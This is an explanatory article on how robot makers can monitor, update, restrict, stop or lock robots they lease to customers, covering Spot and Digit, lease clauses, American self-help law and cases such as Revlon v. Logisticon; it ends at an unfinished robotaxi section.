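# Remote manufacturer control over AI robots leased to customers

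## How robot rental works and what the maker can do from a distance

Remote manufacturer control is the ability of a robot's maker to monitor, update, restrict, steer, stop or disable the robot over a network after it has been delivered to a customer's warehouse, hospital or home. Makers of cars, phones and farm machinery have some of the same powers over their products. Robots are a harder case because a moving machine can injure people, so somebody may need to stop it quickly, but stopping robots immediately harms a business that relies on them for its daily work.

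Rental strengthens the maker's position. Under robots-as-a-service (RaaS), a customer pays a recurring fee that also covers software, monitoring and repair, and the provider keeps ownership. The provider is usually the maker, the company that builds the robot and controls its software. It can also be a leasing firm. The investor Sankar (2026) mentions one in *Agility Robotics*, Camber Road, which funds hardware sold as a service and holds the leases on its own books. When a leasing firm is the provider, the customer deals with one company that owns the robot and another whose software can switch it off.

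### What it costs to rent a Digit

The clearest public figures come from Agility Robotics, an Oregon company whose two-legged robot Digit carries storage boxes in warehouses and factories. In September 2026 Agility published its finances in an S-4, the registration document for its planned merger with a listed shell company. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, sets out the two ways in which Agility offers the coming model, Digit v5. A renting customer pays about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, and Agility keeps the robot. A buyer pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility assumes that a robot lasts five years, which gives these totals:

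- Renting: $25,000 + (60 × $8,500) = $535,000
- Owning: $200,000 + $20,000 + (5 × $36,000) = $400,000

Renting costs $135,000 more than buying, or about a third. The extra money compensates Agility for paying for the robot up front and for the risk of getting it back early. Software and repair are included in both totals. Each robot costs about $150,000 to build at launch, which Agility recovers immediately from a sale but, by Sankar's calculation, only after about 21 months of rent. Its largest rental order runs for three years, two fewer than the robot's expected life. A customer who leaves after three years has paid $331,000, about the same as the $328,000 an owner has spent by then. The renter gives up the robot's remaining two years but avoids keeping a machine that may be out of date. Early obsolescence is a real possibility, since Agility wrote $2.8 million off its equipment in 2025,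 and Sankar reads the write-down as older robots leaving the books before their five years were up.

The maker has a financial as well as a safety interest in remote control. For most of the first two years of a rental, Agility has not yet recovered what it spent on the robot, which is in someone else's building. Agility accounts for these deals as service contracts, not leases. According to Sankar, this reflects a judgement that the customer is buying a working Digit and does not control any specific one.

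The rental business is still small. GeekWire names the car-parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm and the online retailer Mercado Libre as users of Digit, and Crowe counts nine customer sites. Some of these customers may own their robots. Outright sales made up 87% of Agility's $1.8 million in net sales in 2025, and all its rental income was part of a $213,349 line that also covered training and other services. At the new price, $213,349 would rent one robot for about 25 months. The growth is in orders. One undisclosed customer has signed a three-year rental for 1,000 robots, worth more than $300 million, on the condition that Agility meets certain milestones and specifications. Robots other than humanoids are also for rent. Boston Dynamics leases its four-legged inspection robot, Spot, under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023).

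### The maker's powers, from watching to taking back

A maker that owns a connected robot has seven powers over it, listed in this table from mildest to most forceful. A different part of the system carries out each one.

| Power | What happens | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | The maker receives data on use, faults and surroundings | On-board logging and cloud fleet software |
| Updating | New software replaces the old | A signed update, which the robot checks before installing |
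| Restricting functions | Some features stop working | A licence or other expiring permission |
| Steering | Someone at a distance takes over the robot's actions (an override) | A human operator, working through fleet software |
| Stopping | The robot halts now because it may do harm | The on-board safety controller |
| Locking | The robot cannot work until someone with authority lifts the block | An expired permission or a signed lock command |
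| Taking back | The robot leaves the customer's premises | People with a vehicle, relying on ownership and the contract |

Boston Dynamics' documentation for Spot shows how most of these remote powers work in practice. As standard, Spot records its running time, distance walked, falls, collisions, faults and when it lost its connection. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the company receives this information whenever the robot, its tablet controller or the fleet software, Orbit, is online. Customers can turn the reporting off on the Enterprise version but not on the Explorer version. Images and sound are sent only in separate service logs, which customers choose whether to send but cannot read, because Boston Dynamics encrypts them. Agility has a comparable cloud platform, Arc, through which customers run fleets of its Digit robots. Agility Robotics (2025) advertises Arc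 as giving customers "complete control" of those fleets.

Software updates give the maker more control than monitoring does, because new software can change how every other control behaves. According to Boston Dynamics' white paper on Spot's security (2024), the company signs each release with a private key that it holds in-house. The robot contains the matching public key and installs a release only if the signature is valid. Each time the robot starts, it checks the signatures on every layer of software in turn, and it will not operate if anyone has altered a program. The customer's administrator decides when to install a release, so the customer can delay the maker's software but cannot replace it with its own. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the company's warehouse robot, Stretch, in which the maker holds the signing key and the owner decides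 when to update.

Updating Spot now involves less of a physical barrier. In 2024 an administrator had to load each release onto the robot by hand, and Boston Dynamics presented the absence of an over-the-air service as a security advantage. The Robot Report notes that Spot can receive updates over the air since version 5.0 of Orbit. For the cloud version of Orbit, Boston Dynamics' *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2024) let the company install a new version itself, without waiting for the customer, to fix a serious bug or vulnerability. An update channel is also a target for attackers, since anyone who steals the key or finds a flaw in the check gains the maker's power over every robot that accepts the update.

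A maker can restrict a robot's functions by changing its licence, without changing the software. According to an interface file by Boston Dynamics (2022), Spot's licence contains the robot's serial number, the first and last dates on which the licence is valid, and a list of enabled features. Software can check whether the licence is valid, expired or not yet valid. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* list an error that appears when someone tries to record a route or upload a map with an invalid licence. Direct control of the robot's joints needs a separate licence. When The ITAM Review's *The Software Licensing of Robots* compared robot dogs, customers on the Explorer tier could record and replay maps of up to one kilometre in total, while Enterprise customers could go further with the same hardware.

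Only an operator with the right to command the robot can steer it. Spot's operators are normally the customer's staff, who drive it by tablet or through Orbit. Boston Dynamics' technicians have a separate remote login for servicing, which the company promises to use only during support incidents, with advance notice and the customer's consent. The technicians' credentials expire after a short time, and a log records which employee received access to which robot. The customer doesn't have to rely on the company's promise alone, because it can block the connection at its own firewall and the robot will still work normally.

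A remote stop and a lockout both leave a robot standing still, but they serve different purposes. A remote stop is for when the robot may hurt someone in the next few seconds, so it has to work in the middle of a task. A lockout controls whether the robot may work at all, and the reason may be a safety defect, a theft or an unpaid bill. If the reason is an unpaid bill, the lockout can wait until the robot has put down its load and walked back to its charging dock, because the maker loses very little by the delay. People on the site can find out what went wrong and restart a stopped robot, but a lockout has to be lifted by whoever holds the authority to do so, which may be a company on another continent.

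### Check-ins, and what happens when the signal lapses

A stop command doesn't work if the network fails before it reaches the robot. Engineers get around this by making the robot stop when it no longer receives regular check-in messages. The *E-Stop Service* page of Boston Dynamics' developer documentation describes the procedure for Spot.

1. A program sends the robot a configuration, which states how many outside devices must check in and how long each may stay silent. The new configuration wipes out any earlier one. Until the devices register, the robot behaves as though one of them had ordered it to cut motor power.
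2. Each device registers for its role in the configuration. The simplest arrangement has one device, such as the tablet that an operator carries.
3. The device checks in. The robot replies with a number, the challenge, and the device's next check-in must contain that number with every binary digit flipped, so that 1010 becomes 0101. The very first check-in always fails, because the device has no challenge to answer yet, but the robot's reply supplies one.
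4. The robot allows motor power only while every registered device has checked in on time and none has asked for a stop. A wrong answer does not reset the clock.

Flipping the digits takes no secret knowledge, so a correct answer shows only that a live program is at the other end of the connection. A separate login establishes whose program it is. The time limits can be long. The robot's firmware (the low-level software built into its hardware) verifies the messages for one device with a special role, and even this device may have a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, a little over 18 hours. An operator who wants the robot to stop within seconds has to set a much shorter limit.

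When a device misses its deadline, the motors lose power. That is a crude response to bad Wi-Fi, and Boston Dynamics has since added a more gradual one. Its *Keepalive Service* lets a program give the robot a policy, which is a list of actions with a delay for each. In the documentation's example, the robot records the event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts to walk back the way it came after 15, shuts off its motors after 25, and turns itself off completely after 60. Every check-in resets the timer, so a robot that regains the signal on its way back doesn't reach the later steps. One reason for walking back, according to Popular Science's *Boston Dynamics gave its dog-like robot a charging dock and an arm*, is that a robot that wandered on without instructions might walk off the edge of an offshore platform.

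Spot uses similar signals to determine who is in command. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes a software object that the company calls a "lease", though it is unrelated to renting the robot and "control token" is a clearer name. Only one program at a time can hold the token for a given part of the robot, such as the arm or the legs, and the robot rejects commands from anyone else. The holder must keep sending signals. If they stop for long enough, the token goes stale and another program may claim it, but if the first holder resumes its signals before another program does, the token becomes valid again. A program can also take the token by force, which the documentation reserves for a human who knows what they are taking control from. Tokens are numbered, and the robot obeys the holder of the newest one. If a program takes token 6 while a tablet still holds token 5, the robot ignores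 the tablet. A remote override needs a mechanism like this, or two operators could send a robot contradictory orders.

All these mechanisms serve Spot's operator. The customer usually runs the device that checks in, programs can delete a keepalive policy at any time, and since software release 3.3 the robot can work without any of these check-ins. A maker could use the same technique for its own purposes if the check-in messages had to come from its server and the customer could not remove the requirement. The robot would then stop working whenever the messages stopped arriving, whatever the cause.

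### How long a lockout takes

Expiring permissions apply this idea over days or months. Spot's annual licence is a mild version. Heavy Equipment Guide's *Boston Dynamics' Spot 3.2 makes the jump from data collection* reports that a robot with a network connection can fetch its licence automatically, and Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1* mentions a manual route for robots on isolated networks. A maker that relied only on the expiry date might wait most of a year for a restriction to take effect. Shorter permissions act faster but have a drawback, as the following example shows.

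Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a maker's server issues a rented robot a permission that lasts 24 hours, and the robot requests a new one when it runs out. If no new permission comes, the robot keeps working for a grace period of 48 hours, then returns to its dock and locks. If the customer stops paying and the maker stops renewing the permission, the robot works for whatever time is left on its last permission, up to 24 hours, plus the 48-hour grace period. The lockout therefore takes between two and three days.

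A network failure has exactly the same effect, because the robot cannot tell a maker who refuses from a maker it cannot reach. An outage of less than 48 hours never idles this robot. An outage of four days, or 96 hours, always does, and for at least 24 hours, even if the customer has paid every bill. Shorter permissions change both results:

| Permission | Grace period | Longest wait for a lockout | Idle time in a four-day outage |
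|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 24 to 48 hours |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 72 to 84 hours |
| 1 hour | none | 1 hour | 95 to 96 hours |

The shortest permission to operate expires after an hour unless renewed. This lets the maker lock the robot within an hour, but it also means that any network fault longer than an hour stops the customer's work. The maker sets how long permissions last, while the customer bears most of the losses from an outage, so a maker left to itself may well choose times that are too short.

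A better design can loosen the connection between the two columns. The maker could send a signed lock command that takes effect on arrival, and keep the long grace period for robots that lose contact. Robots that are online would then lock at once, while those with a broken connection would keep working for two or three days. But a customer who expects a lockout can unplug the network, which brings back the 72-hour wait. That delay is hardly a disaster if the customer owes money, but it could be if a robot has a dangerous defect, so a stop that somebody on the site can trigger is better for defects.

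### Stopping a robot without causing an accident

Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but it can be dangerous with a robot that needs power to stay upright. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns developers that Spot drops if its motors lose power abruptly. An old edition of the company's *Spot User Guide* cautions that a fall can injure operators and bystanders, and tells people to stay at least two metres away. Digit is about 5 feet 9 inches tall and lifts up to 35 pounds, so its fall could do more harm. A robot arm bolted to the floor may drop whatever it is holding when it loses power.

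A stop should therefore end in a safe state, one in which the halted machine endangers nobody. For Spot, that means sitting on the ground. Its check-in system has one stop level that cuts motor power immediately and another that halts the robot and sits it down before cutting power. Boston Dynamics recommends the gentler one where possible, but the right choice depends on the danger. If the robot is pressing someone against a wall, sitting down first may take too long. A maker's employee working remotely often can't see this the way a person in the room can, which counts against leaving emergency stops to the maker alone.

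Safety standards for industrial robots already distinguish several kinds of stop. The main one is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* sets out the requirements:

- An emergency stop is mandatory and must end all hazardous functions of the machine.
- A protective stop is also mandatory. It must end the hazardous functions that the protective devices, such as sensors around the robot, are there to control.
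- A normal stop, for instance at the end of a shift, must happen safely, without the robot unintentionally releasing its load. It is new in this edition, partly because workers had been misusing the emergency stop for the purpose.

The standard also sets how reliable each function must be, on a scale from a to e, where e is the strictest. The default is c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop. Designers may use other levels if they carry out a fuller risk assessment.

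Much of the market for rented robots falls outside these rules. The second part of the standard, from ISO (2025), has clauses on power loss, remote control and cybersecurity, but it excludes household products, healthcare, places open to the public and the movement of robots that ride on mobile platforms. A committee is writing a separate standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, for machines like Spot and Digit. It will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, but it also excludes homes. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, dates the start of work on this standard to July 2025, and the text was still a committee draft in June 2026. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, which dates from 2014, and its revision was still unpublished in April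 2026. A company that rents a humanoid today therefore relies largely on the maker's judgement about what a safe stop is.

A stop that acts directly on the hardware is more dependable than one that the robot's AI must obey. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* describes such a stop on Spot, a physical button at the rear of the body that cuts power to the motors. The motors cannot start while any of the robot's stops, hardware or software, is active. The button works without a network or any help from the maker. Because it cuts power, anyone who presses it while Spot is standing should expect the robot to drop.

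## Boston Dynamics' Spot: what a robot lease lets the maker do

Boston Dynamics' published standard lease for Spot, in the version of 11 December 2025, gives the company broad rights to end the lease and collect the robot, but contains nothing about switching it off remotely. The company may have the technical means to do so, but whether it has the right depends on the software licence inside the lease and on American commercial law.

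### What the customer agrees to

Under clause 2.2, Spot remains the maker's "sole and exclusive property", and the customer has only a right to use it. But the customer carries most of the risk. From delivery until return, the customer must insure the robot and pay for theft or damage, except for defects covered by the warranty. If the robot is destroyed, the customer owes its replacement value plus any unpaid rent. The maker may inspect the robot in person during business hours, on ten days' written notice.

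Clause 8.2 bans customers from using Spot to harm or intimidate a person or an animal, as a weapon or to enable a weapon, for any illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purpose, for unstructured use in a home, or anywhere that would contaminate it so badly that it could not be washed clean. American police forces and other public safety agencies must publish a policy on their use of the robot before they receive it. The clause's list of "Prohibited Uses" also includes much milder conduct, such as opening the robot or repairing it without the maker's permission, except where the law allows this.

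### Default, and an inconsistency about notice

A customer who leaves rent unpaid for 30 days is in default. Boston Dynamics must then give ten days' written notice before it uses its remedies, so a missed payment can lead to cancellation after 40 days at the earliest. A material breach is an immediate default under clause 10.2, while clause 10.4 allows 30 days to fix a failure to perform a material obligation. Many failures fit both descriptions, so the company could choose the clause without the grace period.

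Clause 10.8 lets Boston Dynamics act once it receives "credible information" that the customer intends to violate a law or a material term of the lease, even if the customer has not yet done so. The lease does not define "credible" or require the company to show the customer its evidence. Acting early makes sense if the customer plans to arm the robot, because someone could be injured while the company waits for proof. It is harder to justify if the customer plans to hire an independent repairer, which the clause also covers.

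If the customer defaults, Boston Dynamics may cancel the lease, demand all the remaining rent at once, claim damages, repossess the robot or use any other remedy the law provides. If Boston Dynamics defaults or becomes insolvent, the customer may cancel the lease and recover rent it paid in advance.

The damages formula is severe. Suppose a customer defaults with 12 months left at $3,000 a month, and a replacement Spot costs $75,000. Clause 11.3 adds the $36,000 of future rent to the $75,000, for a total of $111,000 before legal costs, and the customer also has to return the robot. A court might well refuse to award this much, because an owner who gets its robot back has not lost the robot's value. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on business dealings that American states have enacted with some variations, requires the damages agreed in a lease to be reasonable in light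 of the harm the parties expected.

Clause 11 is inconsistent about whether the company must give notice before repossessing the robot. Its opening words require ten days' written notice for every remedy, but clause 11.4 lets the company take the robot "without notice to Customer" and "with or without legal process". This could mean that the company must give ten days' notice that it intends to act, but need not say which day it will collect the robot. It could also mean that repossession is an exception that needs no notice. The first reading gives both phrases some effect, and courts often resolve an ambiguity against whoever drafted the contract, so the customer probably has the better argument.

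If so, the company would have to wait ten days before sending anyone to retrieve a Spot, even after learning that the customer was turning it into a weapon. A remote lockout would be much faster, but the lease doesn't mention one.

### Liability and data

If Boston Dynamics wrongly locked a robot, the customer would recover little. Clause 13.2 caps the maker's liability at the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, which is $36,000 in the example above, even if a plant went without inspections for weeks. Clause 13.1 bars both sides from claiming indirect losses, and clause 4.1.4 excludes the maker's liability for "any interruption of service or loss of use". The customer's liability to the maker is not capped.

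Clause 13.3 gives the customer one possible way around the limits in clause 13, because it removes them when someone breaches clause 14, the software licence. The exception seems aimed at customers who copy or misuse the software. But a customer who had kept to the lease could argue that the maker breached the licence it had granted by locking the robot. The customer would still have to overcome clause 4.1.4.

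Clause 15 lets the company use performance and application data from the robot "in perpetuity" to answer support requests and improve its products. Clause 14.3 lets it indefinitely keep customer-provided images and measurements of the surroundings. Innovation & Infrastructure Review's *The Robot Is Not the Problem* notes that many robot service agreements give the maker the right to train on data its machines record. It advises customers to insist on owning that data and to license it for training only for a limited time.

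The two purposes in clause 15 do not obviously include checking for breaches of the lease, which is the use of the data that matters most for remote control. The subscription terms of Standard Bots, an American company that rents out robot arms, are more explicit. They give the company remote access to everything stored on the robot, let it use those records to enforce the agreement, and authorise it to monitor the customer's system or network for compliance.

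### Could the software licence support a lockout?

Clause 14.1 grants the customer a licence to use Spot's software "Subject to your compliance with the Lease". Boston Dynamics could argue that a customer in breach has lost the right to run the software, and that the company may therefore disable the robot, which can't walk without it. The company already has the means to do this, because Spot's licence expires and the company could decline to issue another.

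If a breach ends the customer's licence, the maker can sue the customer for running the software, but it doesn't follow that the maker may lock the robot without going to court. The argument would also allow too much. Any breach would end the licence, so the company could lock a Spot on the first day that rent was late, or because somebody had put a sticker on it, which clause 7.5 forbids. The 30 days for late rent and the ten days' notice would then give the customer no protection.

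The terms for customers who buy their robots weaken the argument further, because they expressly let the maker disable robots it has sold, while the lease gives it no express power to disable robots it still owns. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), dated the same day as the lease, automatically end a buyer's licence if the buyer uses Spot to harm or intimidate, as a weapon, for an illegal or ultra-hazardous purpose, or in an unstructured way at home. The company then "may disable some or all Product functionality". The same penalty applies to a university that bought at the academic discount and uses its robot for other work. The terms do not list late payment as a ground for disabling a robot.

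A customer's lawyer would argue that the company knew how to write such a clause and chose to leave it out of the lease. The company's lawyer would reply that a seller needs the clause because it has given up ownership, while a lessor can already take its property back. Neither side could cite what robot makers usually do, since clause 19.5 bars evidence of trade custom. The customer seems to have the stronger argument against an immediate lockout. The company's position is much stronger after a default and ten days' notice, because clause 11.5 then lets it use any remedy available under the law, and the UCC includes a power to disable business equipment.

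### The paintball gun and the "backdoor override"

The best-known argument about disabling a Spot involved a robot that its user had bought. In February 2021, the New York art collective MSCHF announced "Spot's Rampage". According to Techyes' *MSCHF's latest drop lets you control a Boston Dynamics robot*, MSCHF paid $74,500 for a Spot, mounted a paintball gun on its back, and let the public steer it by phone, two minutes at a time, through a gallery of MSCHF's work.

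MSCHF and Boston Dynamics gave different accounts of their earlier discussions. MSCHF wrote on its website that Boston Dynamics hated the idea and had offered it two more Spots for free if it removed the gun. A Boston Dynamics representative told the Daily Dot that MSCHF had first described an art project, and that the company had suggested alternatives after learning about the gun, such as an arm that could hold a paintbrush. MSCHF also warned its audience that the robot might suddenly stop because Boston Dynamics had "a backdoor override built into each and every one", as quoted in The Art Newspaper.

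News reports differed on how much power Boston Dynamics had over a leased robot. Gizmodo Australia reported that the company could remotely disable a robot if its user broke the terms. All Global News' *MSCHF Remote Control Paintball Gun* described a more specific and much weaker power, reporting that the company could refuse to renew the robot's licence and the robot would stop working at its next firmware update. That power could eventually disable a misused robot, but it could hardly have interrupted an afternoon's event, since MSCHF only had to postpone the update.

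The Conversation reported that the event ended with Spot malfunctioning, and Matthew Rayfield, the programmer who worked on the project, recalls on his page *Spot's Rampage* that the robot "didn't make it very long". The breakdown is poor evidence that anyone used an override, because the robot had already fallen over in a trial run, according to Techyes. The episode does show why the contract needs to state the grounds for disabling a robot, because the customer believed there was a secret switch and journalists disagreed about how it worked.

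### How other robot contracts deal with suspension

Other robot companies write suspension into their terms more often than Boston Dynamics does in its lease. Three of the contracts compared here cover ordinary rentals of service and security robots: United Robotics Group's *Lease and Service Conditions ("Robot as a Service")* (2024), governed by German law; RobotLAB's *Terms and Conditions*; and Knightscope's *Machine-as-a-Service Subscription Agreement*, for security robots. Allied Universal's *Robot Machine-as-a-Service (RMaaS) Terms* (2019) are an older example from a security company that rents out other companies' robots.

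Two other documents are useful, although neither is a lease. TinyMobileRobots' *Terms and Conditions* cover robots for outdoor jobs such as marking lines and mowing. The company sells these robots but keeps title until the buyer has paid in full. Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service* license an operating system that other companies install on their own robots.

| Contract | Can the provider suspend the robot? | Grounds | Notice |
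|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics, lease | No express power | Any default opens remedies under general law | 10 days |
| Boston Dynamics, sale | Yes, some or all functions | Weapon use and other banned uses | None stated |
| United Robotics Group | No express power, but it may end the contract at once | Good cause, such as two missed payments in a row | Written termination |
| RobotLAB | Yes, "service suspension" | Late payment | None stated |
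| Knightscope | Yes, "suspension of service" | Undisputed invoice more than 60 days overdue | None stated beyond the 60 days |
| Allied Universal | Yes, "as permitted by law" | Any material breach | 5 days to put it right, if the breach is curable |
| Standard Bots | Yes, "suspend service" | Payment 10 days late, or another default | None for late payment; 10 days to cure some other breaches |
| TinyMobileRobots | Yes, by a remote "Kill Switch" | Any overdue sum | None stated |
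| Intrinsic | Yes | Missed monthly check-in, or a critical update not installed | 15 days for updates; none stated for check-ins |

Most of these companies reserve the right to suspend "service" without saying whether the robot itself will stop. Their definitions of service suggest that it can. RobotLAB's includes "the use of robotic equipment," and Knightscope's covers the machine as well as the software. Only TinyMobileRobots explains how it would shut a robot down. It accepts no liability for loss or damage from the shutdown and says it will restore the robot once the buyer has paid in full.

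Knightscope's customers have the best protection against being locked out over unpaid bills. They have 30 days to pay an invoice and another 60 before the company may suspend service, and they can prevent suspension by disputing the bill. A Standard Bots customer has ten days after the due date to pay, and must pay even if it has a complaint. It also defaults on its robot contract if it defaults on any other contract with the company. None of these terms, apart from Allied Universal's general reference to the law, requires the provider to consider what the robot is doing when service stops.

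United Robotics Group has less need for a suspension clause because it controls the software in other ways. It may install any update it considers necessary without the customer's consent, although the customer pays no rent during the installation. The customer must also accept separate agreements for the robot's essential software. If the customer refuses one, some or all of the robot's functions may stop working, and the rent is still due.

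Renting from a company other than the maker adds another party who can stop the robot. Allied Universal does not have to continue service if its agreement with the robot's maker ends, so a customer could lose the robot over a dispute between the two companies. RobotLAB sends customers who need financing to a separate company, Ascentium Capital, whose agreement may determine who owns the robot. The manufacturer's terms also apply to most of RobotLAB's robots, so a customer who needs financing would usually have to read terms from RobotLAB, Ascentium and the manufacturer.

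Intrinsic's reasons for stopping a robot have more to do with safety than with collecting debts. A critical update may fix a risk of injury or a security hole, and if the customer has not installed it within 15 days, Intrinsic can suspend the software or install the update itself. But Intrinsic can also designate any other update as critical for continued operation and security. The monthly check-in confirms both that the software is current and that the customer is complying with the terms. A robot that loses its internet connection for a month could stop even if both are true.

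Households can find out less before they commit. 1X announced its humanoid NEO at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not cover suspension, and the company shows the full terms only at purchase, after the customer has paid a deposit. The deposit is refundable until 14 days after 1X invites the customer to order. iRobot states outright that when a membership in its subscription for learning to code with a robot ends, "your robot's functionality will terminate entirely".

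### What American law allows after a default

Massachusetts law governs the Spot lease, and the state has adopted Articles 2A and 9 of the UCC. Article 2A covers leases, and Article 9 covers loans secured on property, including sales like TinyMobileRobots', in which the seller keeps title as security for payment. The terms of the contract, not its label, determine which article applies. If a customer can't cancel a "lease" and can buy the robot for a token sum at the end, the law treats the deal as a secured sale. A Spot lease that ends with the robot going back to Boston Dynamics looks like a true lease, as does a three-year rental of a robot that should last five years. A contract for services, in which the customer buys work and has no right to a particular machine, may fall outside both articles.

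Section 2A-525 lets a lessor take its goods back after a default. Instead of removing them, the lessor may "render unusable any goods employed in trade or business". Section 9-609 gives a secured creditor the same choice over equipment. The lessor or creditor can do this without going to court, a practice known as self-help, as long as it doesn't cause a breach of the peace. Disabling makes sense for a printing press or a large machine tool, which is expensive to haul away but easy for a mechanic to disable by removing a part. The wording doesn't require a mechanic, so a software lock can serve the same purpose.

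These provisions supply much of what the Spot lease leaves out. A business that has not paid for 30 days is in default, and after ten days' notice Boston Dynamics could argue that clause 11.5 and section 2A-525 together allow it to lock the robot. That argument would be harder to make after a default under clause 10.8, when the customer may not have done anything wrong yet. The UCC requires good faith from anyone enforcing a contract, so the company would at least have to honestly believe its information. Both sections limit the power to disable to business goods, so it does not cover household robots. Consumers have some separate protections, which states have developed mainly for cars that lenders can lock.

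The UCC does not define a breach of the peace, and courts have worked out its meaning in cases about physical repossession. Violence and threats count, and so, usually, does breaking into a locked building or continuing after the customer objects in person. A breach can also occur without force. In *Stone Machinery v. Kessler* (1970), a Washington appeals court found a breach when a seller brought a sheriff, but no court order, to take a tractor from an unwilling customer, because the sheriff's presence intimidated the customer into giving it up. Under Article 9, a customer cannot waive this protection in advance. Standard Bots has its customers waive notice and a court hearing before repossession, but even if that waiver is valid, it does not permit a breach of the peace.

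A remote lockout seems at first to avoid the problem, since nobody comes to the premises and there is nobody to fight. That is the best argument for it, and in many cases it will succeed. But there are at least three ways in which a lockout could go wrong:

- **Danger to people.** The rule exists to prevent injury and disorder. If a lock takes effect while a robot is carrying a load over a worker or bringing medicine to a patient, a court could find that the creditor created the kind of danger the rule is meant to prevent. A lock that waits until the robot is on its dock largely removes this risk.
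- **The customer's objection.** A customer can stop a repossession agent at the gate by refusing to let the agent in, and the creditor then has to go to court. A customer who learns of a lockout only when the robot stops has no such chance. Notice restores some of it.
- **The way in.** Using the technicians' remote login, which Boston Dynamics reserves for support, to lock a robot for debt would resemble entering a building with a key that the owner had lent for repairs.

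These arguments are largely untested for robots. A lockout can also be unlawful without any breach of the peace, because the maker gains the power to lock the robot only after the customer defaults. A maker that locks a robot over a bill the customer didn't owe has broken the contract, and may be liable for interfering with the customer's possession of the machine.

### Revlon v. Logisticon

The closest precedent for a warehouse robot is a dispute over warehouse software. Logisticon, a small Californian software company, had supplied the cosmetics maker Revlon with a stock management system. Revlon was unhappy with its performance and withheld a payment of about $180,000. In the early hours of 16 October 1990, Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by telephone line and disabled the software.

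Two of Revlon's main distribution centres, in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey, came to a halt. Revlon said the shutdown lasted three days, idled hundreds of workers and delayed about $20 million worth of deliveries, more than a hundred times the sum in dispute. Logisticon restored the system and defended its actions as repossessing its own property from a customer that would not pay. Revlon called it extortion and sued in California, on grounds including breach of contract and trespass. The companies settled out of court, so no judge ruled on who was right.

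The dispute shows how much pressure a lockout can put on a customer. Logisticon did not have to prove that its software worked or that Revlon owed the money. Each day of delay cost Revlon far more than the bill, so paying would have been cheaper even if Revlon was right about the defects. A business with hundreds of rented robots and no spare staff would face the same pressure. A large customer can afford to sue afterwards, as Revlon did, but a shutdown may force a small one to give in.

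Other courts have put a lot of weight on whether the customer had agreed to the shutdown or knew it was possible. In *Franks & Son v. Information Solutions* (1988), a federal court in Oklahoma stopped a supplier from using a "drop-dead" device in its software that the customer had not been told about. In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement* (1991), a federal court in Minnesota sided with a company that had remotely deactivated software used by farm-equipment dealers who had stopped paying. The licence let the company end the dealers' right to use the software after a default, and the court treated the deactivation as an exercise of that power. An appeals court upheld the decision the following year.

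The Minnesota case supports Boston Dynamics' position, since clause 14.1 also makes the software licence depend on the customer's compliance. The company would have a stronger legal position if it invoked the licence after a default, with proper notice, as part of cancelling the lease. TinyMobileRobots has done more to address the concern in the Oklahoma case, because it tells buyers about the kill switch before they sign.

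### The model law that restricted electronic self-help

Disputes like Revlon's shaped the drafting of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law on software contracts that the national body for uniform state laws completed in 1999. Section 816 dealt with electronic self-help, meaning the use of electronic means to enforce the end of a licence. A supplier that wanted this power had to meet several conditions:

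1. The customer had to agree separately to the term that allowed it. Accepting the contract as a whole was not enough.
2. The supplier had to give at least 15 days' notice to a person whom the customer had named for the purpose. The notice had to describe the alleged breach and identify someone the customer could contact about it.
3. The supplier could not go ahead if it had reason to know that the shutdown would cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that substantially affected outsiders.

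A supplier that used the power wrongly had to pay damages, which in some circumstances included the customer's indirect losses even if the contract excluded them. That remedy would have mattered to Revlon, whose losses were nearly all indirect. Few of the robot contracts above would meet these conditions. TinyMobileRobots promises no notice before it uses its kill switch, and the Spot lease's ten days' notice is five days too short. The third condition suits robots particularly well because it depends on whether the shutdown would be dangerous, and it applies even if the customer owes the money.

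Critics still thought that section 816 gave suppliers too much power. Business software users, consumer groups and many state attorneys general opposed UCITA, partly because an intruder could trigger a shutdown device. Its drafters gave way in 2002 and amended the model law to ban electronic self-help altogether. Virginia and Maryland had already enacted it in 2000, but no other state followed. Several states passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that invoked it, and the drafters stopped promoting it in 2003.

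Even in Virginia and Maryland, it is unclear whether UCITA would cover a rented robot. The law generally excludes software that comes as part of other goods, unless the goods are a computer or people ordinarily acquire them largely to use the software. It is more likely to cover a robot valued for its ability to find its way around a building than the software in a car's brakes, which it excludes. In the other 48 states, a business that rents a robot is entitled to advance warning of a lockout only if its contract requires it or a court interprets the general law to require it.

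## Robotaxi recalls: what remote control does for safety

The strongest evidence that remote control prevents harm comes from robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, owns and runs its cars rather than leasing them to customers. It also controls their software, so it has every power a robot lessor could want and needs nobody's permission to use it. Waymo has corrected dangerous faults across its whole fleet within weeks, and once within a day. But cars that depend on a central service can all stop in traffic at the same time, as happened in San Francisco in 2025 and in Wuhan in 2026.

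### The school bus recall

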